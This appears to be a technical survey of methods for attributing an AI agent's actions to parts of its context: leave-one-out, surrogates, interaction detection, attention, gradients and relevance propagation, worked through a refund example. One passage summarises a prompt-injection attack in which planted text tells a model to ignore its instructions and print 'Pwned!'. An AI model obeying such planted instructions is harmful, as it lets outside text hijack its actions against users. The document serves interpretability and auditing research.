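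Suppose a run contains 20 tool calls and the analyst treats each call and each result as a separate segment. In a typical sample, half of the call-result pairs will then be broken, meaning that only the call or only the result remains. The chance that a sample has no broken pairs is about one in a million. If the model reacts to the broken format, the regression will attribute some of that reaction to the segments that were missing.

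Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a call and its result as one segment. For HotpotQA, Cohen-Wang and colleagues similarly kept a document's title whenever any of its sentences remained. But a later call may still use an order number from a removed result, and a thought may refer to a removed message. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that even in ordinary text, deleting a sentence about Charlie can make the "he" in the next sentence refer to John.

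The samples also differ greatly from the context the agent acted on. If each of 50 segments is kept with probability one half, the chance that at least 45 remain is about two in a billion. The surrogate is therefore fitted almost entirely to contexts with around 25 segments missing, and the analyst extrapolates from these to contexts with only one or two missing. This may be harmless when the segments are sentences in a news article, but a model that has lost half its instructions and results may be doing a different task.

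Keeping more of the context in each sample makes the samples more realistic, but fewer of them then lack both copies, which weakens the surrogate's main advantage. If each segment stays with probability q, M matters only when T is absent, so its least-squares weight is 5 × (1 − q). At q = 0.5 that is 2.5. At q = 0.9 it is 0.5, which puts M below the user message's weight of 1. As q approaches 1, M's weight approaches zero, which is its leave-one-out score.

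A more practical compromise is to randomly remove sentences within one message. Qian and colleagues first pick out an important message by its prefix gain, and they list a linear surrogate as one option for scoring its sentences. The rest of the transcript up to that point stays intact, and the tool calls keep their results.

### When instructions and data act together

A linear model also assumes that each segment has the same effect whatever else is in the context. But the effect of an instruction often depends on the data it applies to. Wang and colleagues describe an attack in which one passage gives Bob's favourite phrase as "Pwned!" and another tells the model to ignore its instructions and output Bob's favourite phrase. The model prints "Pwned!" only if both passages are in the context.

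Suppose the policy and the shipping record from the earlier case, which matter only together, add 5 to the log-odds. A least-squares fit over all combinations gives each a weight of 2.5. M and T received the same weights, although they are substitutes and the policy and record are each useless alone. Only the intercept differs. The shop would need to know which case it was in, because deleting either the policy or the record stops their effect, while deleting only M or only T achieves nothing. Leave-one-out separates the cases, since it would give the policy and the record 5 each.

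The surrogate can distinguish them too if it has an extra term for the pair. Adding a term for M × T makes the fit to the refund example exact:

log-odds = −3 + 5M + 5T − 5(M × T) + U − P

The coefficient of −5 is the same interaction between M and T that appeared when they were removed as a pair. For the policy and record, the interaction coefficient would be +5 and the separate weights would be zero. Interactions are difficult to include because 50 segments have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and the analyst doesn't know in advance which ones matter.

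*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds the few combinations with large effects without listing every possible one. It chooses the removal patterns using error-correcting codes, which engineers developed to recover messages from noisy signals, and then decodes the measurements to identify those combinations. The paper's simplest example is a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately attribute the review's positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" individually, while SPEX attributes it to the two words together. In a HotpotQA question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

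Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. In the model's version of the trolley problem, the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, so there was no reason to pull the lever, but the model chose the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. Shapley-style scores attributed the mistake mainly to the two appearances of the word "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction that combined both appearances with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, which the separate word scores show much less clearly.

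SPEX needs about 20,000 scoring passes for 100 segments. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this roughly tenfold by using a pattern they found in two tasks: when a large group of inputs interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups usually do too. They fit boosted decision trees, which build up combinations one input at a time, to the results of random removals, then extract the important interactions from the trees. On four datasets of reviews, questions and captioned images, this method predicted the effects of new removals about 15% to 25% better than LASSO. LASSO stopped improving with more removals, which suggests that its errors came from the linear form rather than a shortage of data.

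This still takes many removals to explain one action. For 50 segments, Butler and colleagues' method would use about 560 to 2,260 removals, compared with the 32 that ContextCite can use. Their regularity also might not hold for agents. A policy and a record that each do nothing alone can still show individual effects when averaged over random removals, but two segments that reverse each other's effect may not.

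More recent work has similarly limited coverage. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) uses a surrogate that can represent interactions between pairs, and reports a 25% higher correlation with measured leave-one-out effects than linear surrogates and another standard baseline. The experiments covered mathematical reasoning, examples supplied in a prompt, and reinforcement learning with several objectives. The results are good evidence that linear surrogates miss real interactions, but they don't establish how many removals are needed to find the important ones in an agent's transcript.

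## Attention weights as attribution scores

Attention attribution doesn't need new scoring passes for every action, as leave-one-out and surrogates do. The model already computes attention weights when it generates the action, so the analyst only has to record and add them up. The totals may or may not match the effects of removing segments.

### From weights to a segment score

In each attention head, every token position has three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Position i draws on position j according to how well i's query matches j's key:

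match(i, j) = (query i · key j) / √m

weight(i, j) = exp(match(i, j)) / Σ exp(match(i, k))

output(i) = Σ weight(i, j) × value j

Here m is the number of entries in a query or key, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The sums run over every position that position i can attend to. The second line turns the matches into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

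To score a segment s in one head h, the analyst adds up the weights on the segment's tokens and averages the result over the N tokens of the action:

attention_h(s) = (1/N) × Σ Σ weight_h(i, j), for i in the action and j in s

If an action has two tokens, and a head's attention weights from them to a segment total 0.3 and 0.1, the head's score for that segment is the average, 0.2. The plain attention score is the average of these head scores over all heads in all layers.

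Summing attention weights over a segment's tokens favours long segments. If every token received the same weight, a tool result of 400 tokens would score 40 times as high as an instruction of 10 tokens. Dividing by length removes this bias but can hide a single decisive line in a long result. Averaging over the action's tokens counts a closing brace as much as the tool's name. An analyst who wants to know why the agent chose a tool can restrict the average to the positions where the model generates the tool's name.

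### Why a large weight need not mean a large effect

An attention head's output depends on both the weights and the values, but attribution scores based on the weights alone leave out the values. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.6 and another a weight of 0.2, and their values have sizes of 0.1 and 2. The first token contributes 0.06 to the output and the second contributes 0.4, so ranking the tokens by weight puts them in the wrong order.

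A large contribution can also have no effect on the agent's action. Each head adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, and those layers may cancel that output or not use it.

Information also moves between positions. In the first layer, the numbers at a position mostly represent the token there. Each layer mixes in information from earlier positions, so by the twentieth layer, attention to the last word of a message may draw on information from the whole message or from much earlier text. In the refund example, the positions of the agent's thought (T) can hold information from the memory note (M), so the refund call could depend on M even if M's tokens get almost no attention weight.

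Finally, attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish a segment that supports the action from one that opposes it. The model has to attend to the policy (P) for the policy to make a refund less likely. The refund formula doesn't specify attention weights, but an invented set shows what could happen:

| Segment | Attention score | Fall in log-odds when removed alone | Surrogate weight |
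|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (P) | 0.30 | −1 | −1 |
| Thought (T) | 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Shipping record (R) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| User message (U) | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory note (M) | 0.05 | 0 | 2.5 |

The remaining 0.10 goes to earlier tokens of the call. The policy ranks first although it counted against the refund. The shipping record ranks above the memory note, which could happen if the model copied the order number from the record. An auditor who read these scores as causes would conclude that the agent refunded the customer because of the policy.

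### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time. They compared each word's attention weight with its gradient and its leave-one-out effect, using a rank correlation in which 0 means no agreement and 1 means the same order. The average correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processed each word separately, the correlations with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the correlations had been lower because the recurrent network mixed information between words before attention was applied.

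Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative film review, the model's attention was mainly on "waste", but moving it to "was" gave the same prediction. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible, so highlighting either one was misleading.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights for three reasons. A trained part of the model computes the weights, so weights that an experimenter inserts by hand don't show what the model could have done. The experimenter can also adjust one weight per token to match a single output, and an average film review in the data had 179 tokens. Finally, a second explanation can exist without making the first one false.

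Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. The models succeeded, but at similar levels of accuracy their weights differed less from the originals than those in the earlier experiment. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used each set of weights to guide a simpler model that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitators' weights. The original weights had evidently captured something about which words mattered. Even so, Wiegreffe and Pinter said the imitators were a reason for caution for anyone who wants one true explanation from attention.

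The weak correlations are the more serious problem for predicting the effect of an edit. Deleting a message changes the text, and the model then computes new weights. It therefore matters more whether the observed weights rank segments by their effect than whether other weights could have produced the old output. The 2019 figures can't establish whether attention weights give this ranking in current models, which have many attention layers and so even more opportunity to mix information between positions.

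### AT2: learning how much each head should count

Plain averaging treats all heads as equally informative, but they do different things. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* gives an example in which a model answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attends to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two other heads attend to apparently unrelated text. The method that *Learning to Attribute with Attention* proposes, AT2, gives each head h its own coefficient θ_h:

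AT2 score(s) = Σ θ_h × attention_h(s)

The sum runs over every head in every layer, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 coefficients. If they were all equal, AT2 would rank segments exactly as plain averaging does, and training starts from that point. It then adjusts the coefficients to predict the results of ablations:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts with the model's responses, and treat each token of the context as a segment.
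2. For each prompt, draw 32 random ablations that keep each segment with a probability of one half. Mask attention to the others in all layers and heads.
3. Have the model score a sentence of its original response under each ablation, and convert the probability to log-odds.
4. Predict each result by adding up the AT2 scores of the segments that remain.
5. Adjust the coefficients to increase the correlation between the predicted and measured results for each prompt, averaged over prompts.

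Running 32 ablations on each of the 2,000 prompts takes 64,000 scoring passes. The coefficients then stay fixed. To explain a new action, the analyst records the attention weights, computes each head's score for each segment and combines the scores using the coefficients. This requires no new ablations and takes less time than one scoring pass.

AT2 uses attention weights to predict attribution scores, but it is still an ablation method because, like ContextCite, it uses ablations to define what a good score is. ContextCite learns a weight for each segment of a context and must learn new weights for the next context, whereas AT2 learns one coefficient for each attention head and applies the same coefficients to every context. On question answering, summarisation and models' written reasoning, AT2 performed nearly as well as surrogates that used many ablations of each example.

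The method, like the linear surrogate, also assumes that effects add up, so at best it would give M and T equal scores. Training maximises a correlation, which doesn't change if all the scores double, so the scores can rank segments but can't by themselves predict the size of an edit's effect. For example, an AT2 score of 2 doesn't mean that the log-odds would fall by 2.

AT2's coefficients can be negative, so it can give a segment a negative score, which plain attention can't. This may not help much with the policy. A head that attends to rules would probably attend both to a policy that forbids refunds and to one that encourages them, and it has the same coefficient in both cases, although the two policies have opposite effects.

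It is also unclear whether the coefficients suit an agent's transcript. They transferred well from a general set of instructions to particular tasks, and from single tokens to whole sentences. But none of the tests involved tool calls, and a model may use different heads when its context is full of tool definitions and results. The coefficients also must be learned separately for each acting model. In Phi-3.5-mini the largest ones were concentrated in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek reasoning model they were spread more evenly. A team could train AT2 on its own agent's transcripts, though checking a few scores against real ablations would still be wise.

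### Attending to the right tool and choosing another

In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) used attention scores to study how agents choose tools. Each segment was a tool definition, which gives the tool's name, parameters and description. Chen added up the attention to each definition and averaged it over heads and layers. Chen measured attention from the tokens of the finished call in some cases, and from the last token of the prompt, before the call began, in others. Chen also computed an attention margin, the correct tool's score minus the average score of the other tools. The subtraction is meant to cancel influences unrelated to the choice, such as the large weight that models tend to put on the first token of any prompt.

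The main test used 300 tasks from BFCL and three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model scored the names of the available tools, and Chen counted the most probable name as its choice. The models chose the wrong tool in 198 of 900 attempts. In 80% of those failures, the correct tool's definition received the most attention from the last token of the prompt, compared with the 21% expected by chance. It received less attention than the chosen tool's definition in only 10% of failures.

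Anyone who used attention to explain these wrong calls would usually have picked, as the cause, the definition of a tool the model did not call. That definition probably made the wrong call less likely, as the policy makes the refund less likely, because removing it would leave the model with one fewer alternative to the wrong tool.

Chen's definition of a choice may exaggerate the mismatch. When the same models wrote their calls freely, they named the correct tool 92.9% of the time instead of 78.0%, or about 64 wrong names rather than 198. At least two-thirds of the 198 failures must therefore have come from the scoring procedure. In many of those cases, attention was highest on the tool the model would have named in a freely written call, which is some evidence for using attention as an attribution score.

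Chen then changed the attention directly by adding a constant to the attention scores between every position and the tokens of one tool's definition. This was done in every layer and head, before the model converted the scores to weights. Adding 8 multiplies a token's weight relative to other tokens by about 3,000. On invented tasks with six tools, changing the constant for the correct tool from −12 to +12 raised that tool's average probability from 0.18 to 0.90. A large positive constant for a wrong tool lowered the correct tool's probability to 0.02.

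On the BFCL tasks, Chen compared this intervention with several others, all of which required knowing the correct tool in advance:

| Change | Wrong choices corrected | Correct choices broken |
|---|---|---|
| Add 8 to matches with the correct definition | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| Do the same but leave out the tool's name | 43.9% | 38.7% |
| Push the model's hidden states towards the correct tool | 90.9% | 1.9% |
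| Raise the output score of the correct name | 59.1% | 0% |
| Move the correct definition to the front | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| Repeat the correct definition | 16.7% | 4.1% |

Editing the prompt helped much less than changing the model's internal computation. Chen concludes that the models had usually registered the correct tool but failed to choose it at the last stage. The second row suggests that part of the benefit came from making the name easier to copy.

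Chen also argues that the 2019 objection doesn't apply here because the experiment changed attention instead of just observing it. The experiment does show that attention can change a choice, but a 3,000-fold increase is weak evidence about whether ordinary differences between weights explain a choice. The results with free writing are more informative. Adding 8 made the models much worse, cutting correct names from 92.9% to 20%. Adding 2, about a sevenfold increase, corrected 67% of the wrong names and broke 4% of the correct ones, but it did not improve the arguments of the calls overall.

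On two models, boosting attention only in the deepest quarter of the layers worked better than boosting it in all layers, and boosting it in either of the first two quarters made the choices worse. This is another reason to doubt scores that average attention over all layers.

### Comparison with a hidden-state probe

A model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each position, can also be used to predict a wrong choice. Chen trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the final layer's hidden state just before the call and compared it with the attention margin. Chen measured how likely each method was to score a random correct choice higher than a random wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

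| Tasks | Model | Attention margin | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, with similar tools | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.922 | 0.97 |
| Invented, with similar tools | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.573 | 0.98 |
| BFCL | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.898 | 0.736 |
| BFCL | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.824 | 0.857 |

Neither is consistently better, and the comparison is uneven. The probe needed labelled examples for training but used only information from before the call. The margin needed no training, but it used the tokens of the finished call and required knowing which tool was correct. When Chen computed the margin from the last token of the prompt instead, its score on BFCL, pooled over three models, fell from 0.893 to 0.787. The probe can warn of a failure, but it doesn't identify which definition affected the choice.

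Chen also built a selector that works without being given the correct tool. When a model's choice was uncertain, the selector picked whichever of the model's three most probable tools received the most attention from the last token of the prompt. This raised the share of correct choices on BFCL from 78.0% to 89.9%, but lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points on scripted airline conversations with several steps. Agents usually act in the middle of multi-step conversations, so success on single requests is weak evidence that attention will identify what drove their actions.

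### Multiplying attention weights by their gradients

An attention score can take account of values, later layers and the direction of an effect if the analyst also measures how the action responds to each weight. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, did this with a technique called attribution patching:

importance(i, j) = weight(i, j) × gradient of the preference with respect to weight(i, j)

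The preference is the log-probability of starting a tool call minus the log-probability of the most likely opening of a refusal. Multiplying its gradient with respect to an attention weight by that weight estimates how much the preference would fall if the weight were zero. The result is negative when the attention lowers the preference, and close to zero when later layers do not use what the head passes on.

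Liu and colleagues used the technique to study why models call tools that can't help. In one of their examples, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, but the only available tool checks Nintendo Switch games. The request supplies a value for both of the tool's fields, title and region, even though the tool can't answer it. Across 5,050 such cases, five models tried to call the tool between 10.5% and 41.9% of the time. When requests and tools were paired at random, the rate never exceeded 0.16%.

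To find the attention responsible, they averaged the importance scores between parts of the prompt and compared them with scores from altered versions of the prompt. One version supplied a tool that could answer the request, and another replaced a field so that the request no longer fitted. The comparison identified two sets of connections in each model. The first mainly checked whether the tool served the user's purpose and counted against calling it. The second matched details of the request to the tool's fields and counted in favour. When a model made a mistaken call, the first set was weaker and the second stronger than when it refused.

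They then tested these roles by scaling up the weights in the first set and scaling down those in the second. On tools they had not used to find the connections, this lowered the rate of mistaken calls by an average of 45.6 percentage points, compared with 11.2 points for a prompt telling the model to refuse unsuitable tools. Accuracy on a general tool-use benchmark changed by at most four points.

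This is better evidence than a raw attention score because changing the weights produced each effect in the predicted direction. But the connections are averages over hundreds of single-turn requests, so they describe how a model usually decides, not why an agent took a particular action. The importance score also considers each weight separately, so M could score near zero in the refund example, as it does with leave-one-out.

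## Gradients as attribution scores

Gradients can also score the context without using attention weights. Let eᵢ be the embedding of token i, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the action score F with respect to eᵢ, with one entry for each number in eᵢ. The model computes F in a forward pass, and a single backward pass then produces the gradients for every token.

Two simple scores use these gradients. The gradient norm ignores the embedding and adds up the sizes of the gradient's entries. Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds the products:

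gradient norm(i) = Σ |entries of gᵢ|

gradient times input(i) = eᵢ · gᵢ

### Estimating a removal from a slope

Gradient times input approximates a removal. Suppose the analyst replaces the embedding of each token in a segment s with a baseline bᵢ, such as a list of zeros. For a small change, the score moves by the slope times the distance:

F(baseline) ≈ F(original) + Σ (bᵢ − eᵢ) · gᵢ, for i in s

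The fall in the action score is therefore:

F(original) − F(baseline) ≈ Σ (eᵢ − bᵢ) · gᵢ, for i in s

If the baseline is zero, the right-hand side is gradient times input, summed over the segment. It estimates the leave-one-out score you would get by replacing the segment with the baseline instead of deleting it, and a single backward pass gives the estimate for every segment. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for a model's internal components, with values from a second prompt as the baseline. They warn that gradients can be an unreliable substitute for real interventions.

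One reason is that the slope may change on the way to the baseline. Suppose the refund example had no thought (T), so that the memory note (M) alone supplied the 5 log-odds, and that half of M's signal was enough to do so. As M's embeddings shrank towards zero, the log-odds would stay the same until the embeddings reached half their size, then fall steadily by 5. The slope at full size is zero, so gradient times input would give M a score of zero, while leave-one-out would give it 5.

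Deletion also has effects that no change to the embeddings can reproduce. It moves every later token to an earlier position, and the deleted tokens no longer take attention weight from the others. A token whose embedding is set to zero keeps its position and can still receive attention weight. Hase and colleagues also found, when they compared removal methods, that zero embeddings are a disruptive baseline. So even a perfect estimate of the effect of setting a message's embeddings to zero could be a poor estimate of what happens when the shop deletes the message.

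### Sign, length and redundancy

Like an attention weight, the gradient norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a segment supported or opposed the action. If a segment in the refund example could be partly present, the slopes for the user message (U) and the policy (P) would be 1 and −1. A score based only on size would rank the two equally, while gradient times input would keep the sign.

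Summing the norm over tokens favours long segments, as summing attention weights does. A 400-token tool result with an average norm of 0.01 gets a total of 4, while a 10-token instruction with an average of 0.1 gets 1. Dividing the sum by the square root of the number of tokens is a compromise between a sum and an average, and gives 0.20 for the tool result and 0.32 for the instruction. Some bias remains, because the tool result would still score about six times as high if every token had the same norm. Gradient times input has less of this problem because positive and negative token scores can cancel, and its derivation gives a plain sum.

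Redundancy defeats both scores. The term (M or T) equals M + T − M × T when each letter is 0 or 1, and this second form also covers values in between. The slope of the refund's log-odds with respect to M is then:

5 × (1 − T)

With T fully present, the slope for the memory note is zero, and by symmetry so is the slope for T. The gradient therefore misses the memory note for the same reason leave-one-out does.

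### Why confident actions get small scores

The choice between log-probability and log-odds matters more for gradients than for ablation. If an action has probability p and log-odds z, then:

log p = −log(1 + exp(−z))

For a choice between refunding and not refunding, the derivative of log p with respect to the log-odds z is 1 − p. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to any input is therefore the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the same input, multiplied by 1 − p. The refund's probability is 0.88, so this factor is 0.12.

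Because the factor is the same for every segment, it doesn't change the ranking for that choice, but it does affect comparisons between actions. Suppose a memory note has a slope of 5 on the log-odds in two runs. If the refund's probability is 0.50 in the first run and 0.99 in the second, the note scores 2.5 and 0.05 respectively on log-probability. An auditor who flagged every segment above 1 would miss the note in the second run, where the agent was more certain.

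The factor also makes gradient times input worse at estimating the effect of a removal. Suppose M were the only source of the 5 and the log-odds fell linearly as M shrank. Gradient times input on the log-odds would correctly estimate a fall of 5. On the log-probability, it would estimate a fall of 0.60, but the actual fall would be 2.92.

In a call with several tokens, each token has its own factor. If the model picks the tool's name with probability 0.999 and then writes a reason using words with probabilities near 0.3, the factor is 0.001 for the name and about 0.7 for each word of the reason. The gradient of the whole call's log-probability will then mostly reflect the wording of the reason, which can change how the segments rank. Scoring the tool's name separately or using log-odds avoids this problem.

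### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with changing slopes by averaging them. The analyst moves the embeddings from the baseline to their original values in small steps, takes the gradient at each step, and computes:

integrated gradients(i) = (eᵢ − bᵢ) · (average of gᵢ along the path)

In the example where half of M's signal was enough, the slope is 10 over the first half of the path and zero over the second, so the average is 5, which is the true effect. If the path is divided into enough steps, the scores of all tokens add up to the difference between the action score at the original embeddings and at the baseline.

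It also helps with redundancy. In the original refund example, suppose all five segments grow together from absent to present. The slope for M starts at 5 and falls steadily to zero as T grows, so M and T each score 2.5. The other segments keep their true effects, and the scores add up to 5, the full change from −3 to 2. These are the Shapley values from before, and the two methods always agree with this way of filling in partial presence. But if the analyst changes only M's embeddings and leaves T in place, M's score is zero again.

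Real models may not behave so neatly between the baseline and the original text. An embedding halfway between zero and the word "refund" doesn't correspond to any token, so the model never received it in training, and the gradients there may have little to do with how the model processes text. Arora and colleagues also cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that covers integrated gradients. It applies to any method whose scores add up to the total change and whose scores for a sum of two models are the sum of the separate scores. Such a method can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in practice.

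### Relevance propagation and leave-one-out

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, changes the backward pass itself. It starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this down to the embeddings. For an ordinary linear layer, the share that unit j passes to its input i is:

relevance passed to i = relevance of j × (contribution of i to j) / (total contribution to j)

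Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is meant to keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer. Attention needs extra rules because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values. AttnLRP sends half through the values and half through the weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax, which turns query-key matches into weights. Software can run these rules as a modified gradient times input, so LRP still takes one backward pass.

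*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies two reasons why relevance scores differ from the effects of removal. The first is that the rule for multiplication splits relevance equally between the multiplied quantities. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, the rule gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The scores therefore depend on the order of multiplication, even though the function is the same. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

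The second reason is the softmax. When all the matches are equal, so are the attention weights, and LRP spreads relevance evenly over the inputs even if they are all close to zero and removing one would change almost nothing. When the matches are large but similar, the weights are again nearly equal, so the slope barely distinguishes between inputs, although removing one could have a large effect.

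To test the first problem, You and colleagues built two small networks that classified handwritten digits using attention without softmax. The networks had the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients was unaffected by the order of multiplication and gave both networks identical scores, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out.

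For the softmax, they used BERT models trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. They masked one token at a time and measured the correlation between each method's scores and the resulting changes. They also removed text in order of score, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the model's outputs in the two runs. A larger gap means the method separates relevant from irrelevant text better. Attention rollout, one of the baselines, multiplies attention weights across layers to trace information back to the input.

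| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Skipping the softmax more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on the longer IMDB reviews. You et al. then skipped it in only some of BERT's 12 layers and concluded that most of the harm from the softmax comes from the middle and later layers. The SST results fit this conclusion well, with a correlation of 0.55 when they skipped the softmax in the last six layers and 0.29 when they skipped it in the first six. The last two layers don't fit the pattern on IMDB, where skipping the softmax in only those layers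 lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

The last two columns give a reason to doubt that LRP should match leave-one-out. On IMDB, both kinds of LRP had about twice the gap of leave-one-out. A long review usually expresses its opinion many times, so masking one token has little effect, and leave-one-out ranks tokens poorly for larger removals. A method can therefore disagree with leave-one-out and still better predict the effect of removing a lot of text. Integrated gradients did badly on both measures. These tests used a small classifier and, for the correlations, single tokens, so the figures may not apply to messages in an agent's transcript.

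### Asking why this action and not another

A contrastive gradient explains the difference between two possible outputs, an approach that Yin and Neubig (2022) applied to language models. It uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities:

contrastive score = logit of the recorded token − logit of the alternative

The analyst takes the gradient of this difference, so anything that pushes both outputs equally cancels out. In the refund example, an order number in the shipping record (R) might help the model write either a refund call or a call that sends a tracking link. An ordinary gradient could give R a high score for that shared effect, but the gradient of the difference would largely remove it. The difference between two logits is also the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the scores don't shrink by a factor of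 1 − p when the model is confident.

The result depends on which alternative the agent's action is compared with. Comparing a refund with a tracking link helps explain why the agent gave money back at all. If the comparison is between refunds of 20 and 10 euros, the scores help explain the amount instead, and the memory note may have nothing to do with that.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AttnLRP to explain why Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters produced a wrong token instead of a correct one. The mistakes came from benchmarks of instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks, and the agent contexts averaged more than 12,000 tokens. Four language models proposed candidates for the first wrong token in each output, and people checked them. The replacement token had to be one that would put the model back on a correct path.

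This last requirement excluded most of the data. Tan and colleagues could use only 17% of 300 agent failures, mainly because they found no suitable alternative token in 68% of cases. They could use about a fifth of the failures in instruction following and coding, and about two-fifths in mathematics. An agent's mistakes often develop over several steps, so it isn't surprising that changing one token rarely fixes them. The results therefore describe an unusually simple kind of failure.

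In most of the usable cases outside mathematics, the annotators thought the token scores alone showed why the model had gone wrong. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word. For example, one request asked for a Shakespearean-style travel plan for Japan without commas, but the smallest model wrote a comma. The scores showed that the word "commas" in the request did not count against the comma in that model, though it clearly did in a larger one. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained even after a more detailed analysis of the model's layers.

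These judgements were fairly subjective. Before discussing the categories, two annotators agreed in 47% to 71% of cases on whether the scores explained a failure. Agreement later reached 88% on a set of 34 coding cases. The reported figures don't cover the agent tasks.

A masking test gives firmer evidence. For 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scored tokens one by one until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice:

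| Method | Average tokens masked | Failures in which the choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Relevance propagation found influential tokens faster than the plain gradient did, but the comparison had no random baseline, so it doesn't show how easily any masking would change the model's choice. A change also counted even if the model didn't switch to the correct token. Tan and colleagues also report that, in the comma example, the plain gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean" while both kinds of LRP highlighted the ban. This is weaker evidence because the model had ignored the ban, so a faithful score might well give it little weight.

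They also checked whether the choice of alternative mattered. For each of 12 failures, they tried three other alternatives, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same. The results were broadly stable, but an auditor who relied on a single token could get a different answer by using a different alternative.

### Building the contrast from an auditor's question

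For an agent, the natural alternative is usually a different action, and the auditor's question can determine which one. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, turn this idea into a method with five steps:

1. Use the question and the recorded action to write an alternative that leaves out whatever the question is about. If the auditor asks where a reservation number came from, the alternative is to proceed without committing to that number.
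2. Add the start of an assistant message that presents the recorded action and the alternative as options A and B. Compute the logit of the recorded action's label minus the logit of the other label, then swap the labels and average the two results. The average is the margin J.
3. Take the gradient of J and compute its norm for each token.
4. Multiply each norm by a factor that is larger for tokens related to the question.
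5. Add up the results for each segment and divide by the square root of its number of tokens, n.

The last three steps amount to:

score(s) = (1/√n) × Σ ‖gradient of J for token i‖ × exp(relevanceᵢ / τ), for i in s

The double bars stand for the gradient norm. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the token's embedding and the average embedding of the question's words, excluding common words such as "which" and "action". It ranges from −1 to 1. The constant τ controls how much relevance matters. Liu and colleagues derive the exponential by seeking weights that favour relevant tokens but stay close to the original distribution of gradient norms, with τ setting the penalty for moving away from it.

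The value of τ makes a large difference. It was set to 0.1 for two of the small models used to compute the scores and 1 for the third. If one token's relevance is 0.3 higher than another's, the relevance term makes its weight 1.35 times as large at τ = 1 but about 20 times as large at τ = 0.1, which could easily outweigh the gradient. Relevance depends only on the words, so at low values of τ the method comes closer to searching the transcript for the question's vocabulary.

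This can help or mislead. In the refund example, P should score high for a question about which policy applied, and the shared vocabulary will help. A question about why the agent gave a refund has no obvious words in common with text about a late parcel, but it shares "refund" with the policy, the memory note and the thought. All three would score higher, although the policy counted against the refund. The gradient norm can't correct this because it has no sign.

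The margin is also an indirect measure of the action. It shows how strongly a model prefers the label "A" or "B" given descriptions of both options, and that preference may depend on different parts of the context from those that led an agent to write a tool call. On labelled agent runs, the contrast was the only added step that improved both of the paper's ranking measures for all three small models. Those models had not taken the actions themselves, so Liu and colleagues describe their results as tracing an action's basis in the visible history, which they distinguish from the causes inside the acting model.

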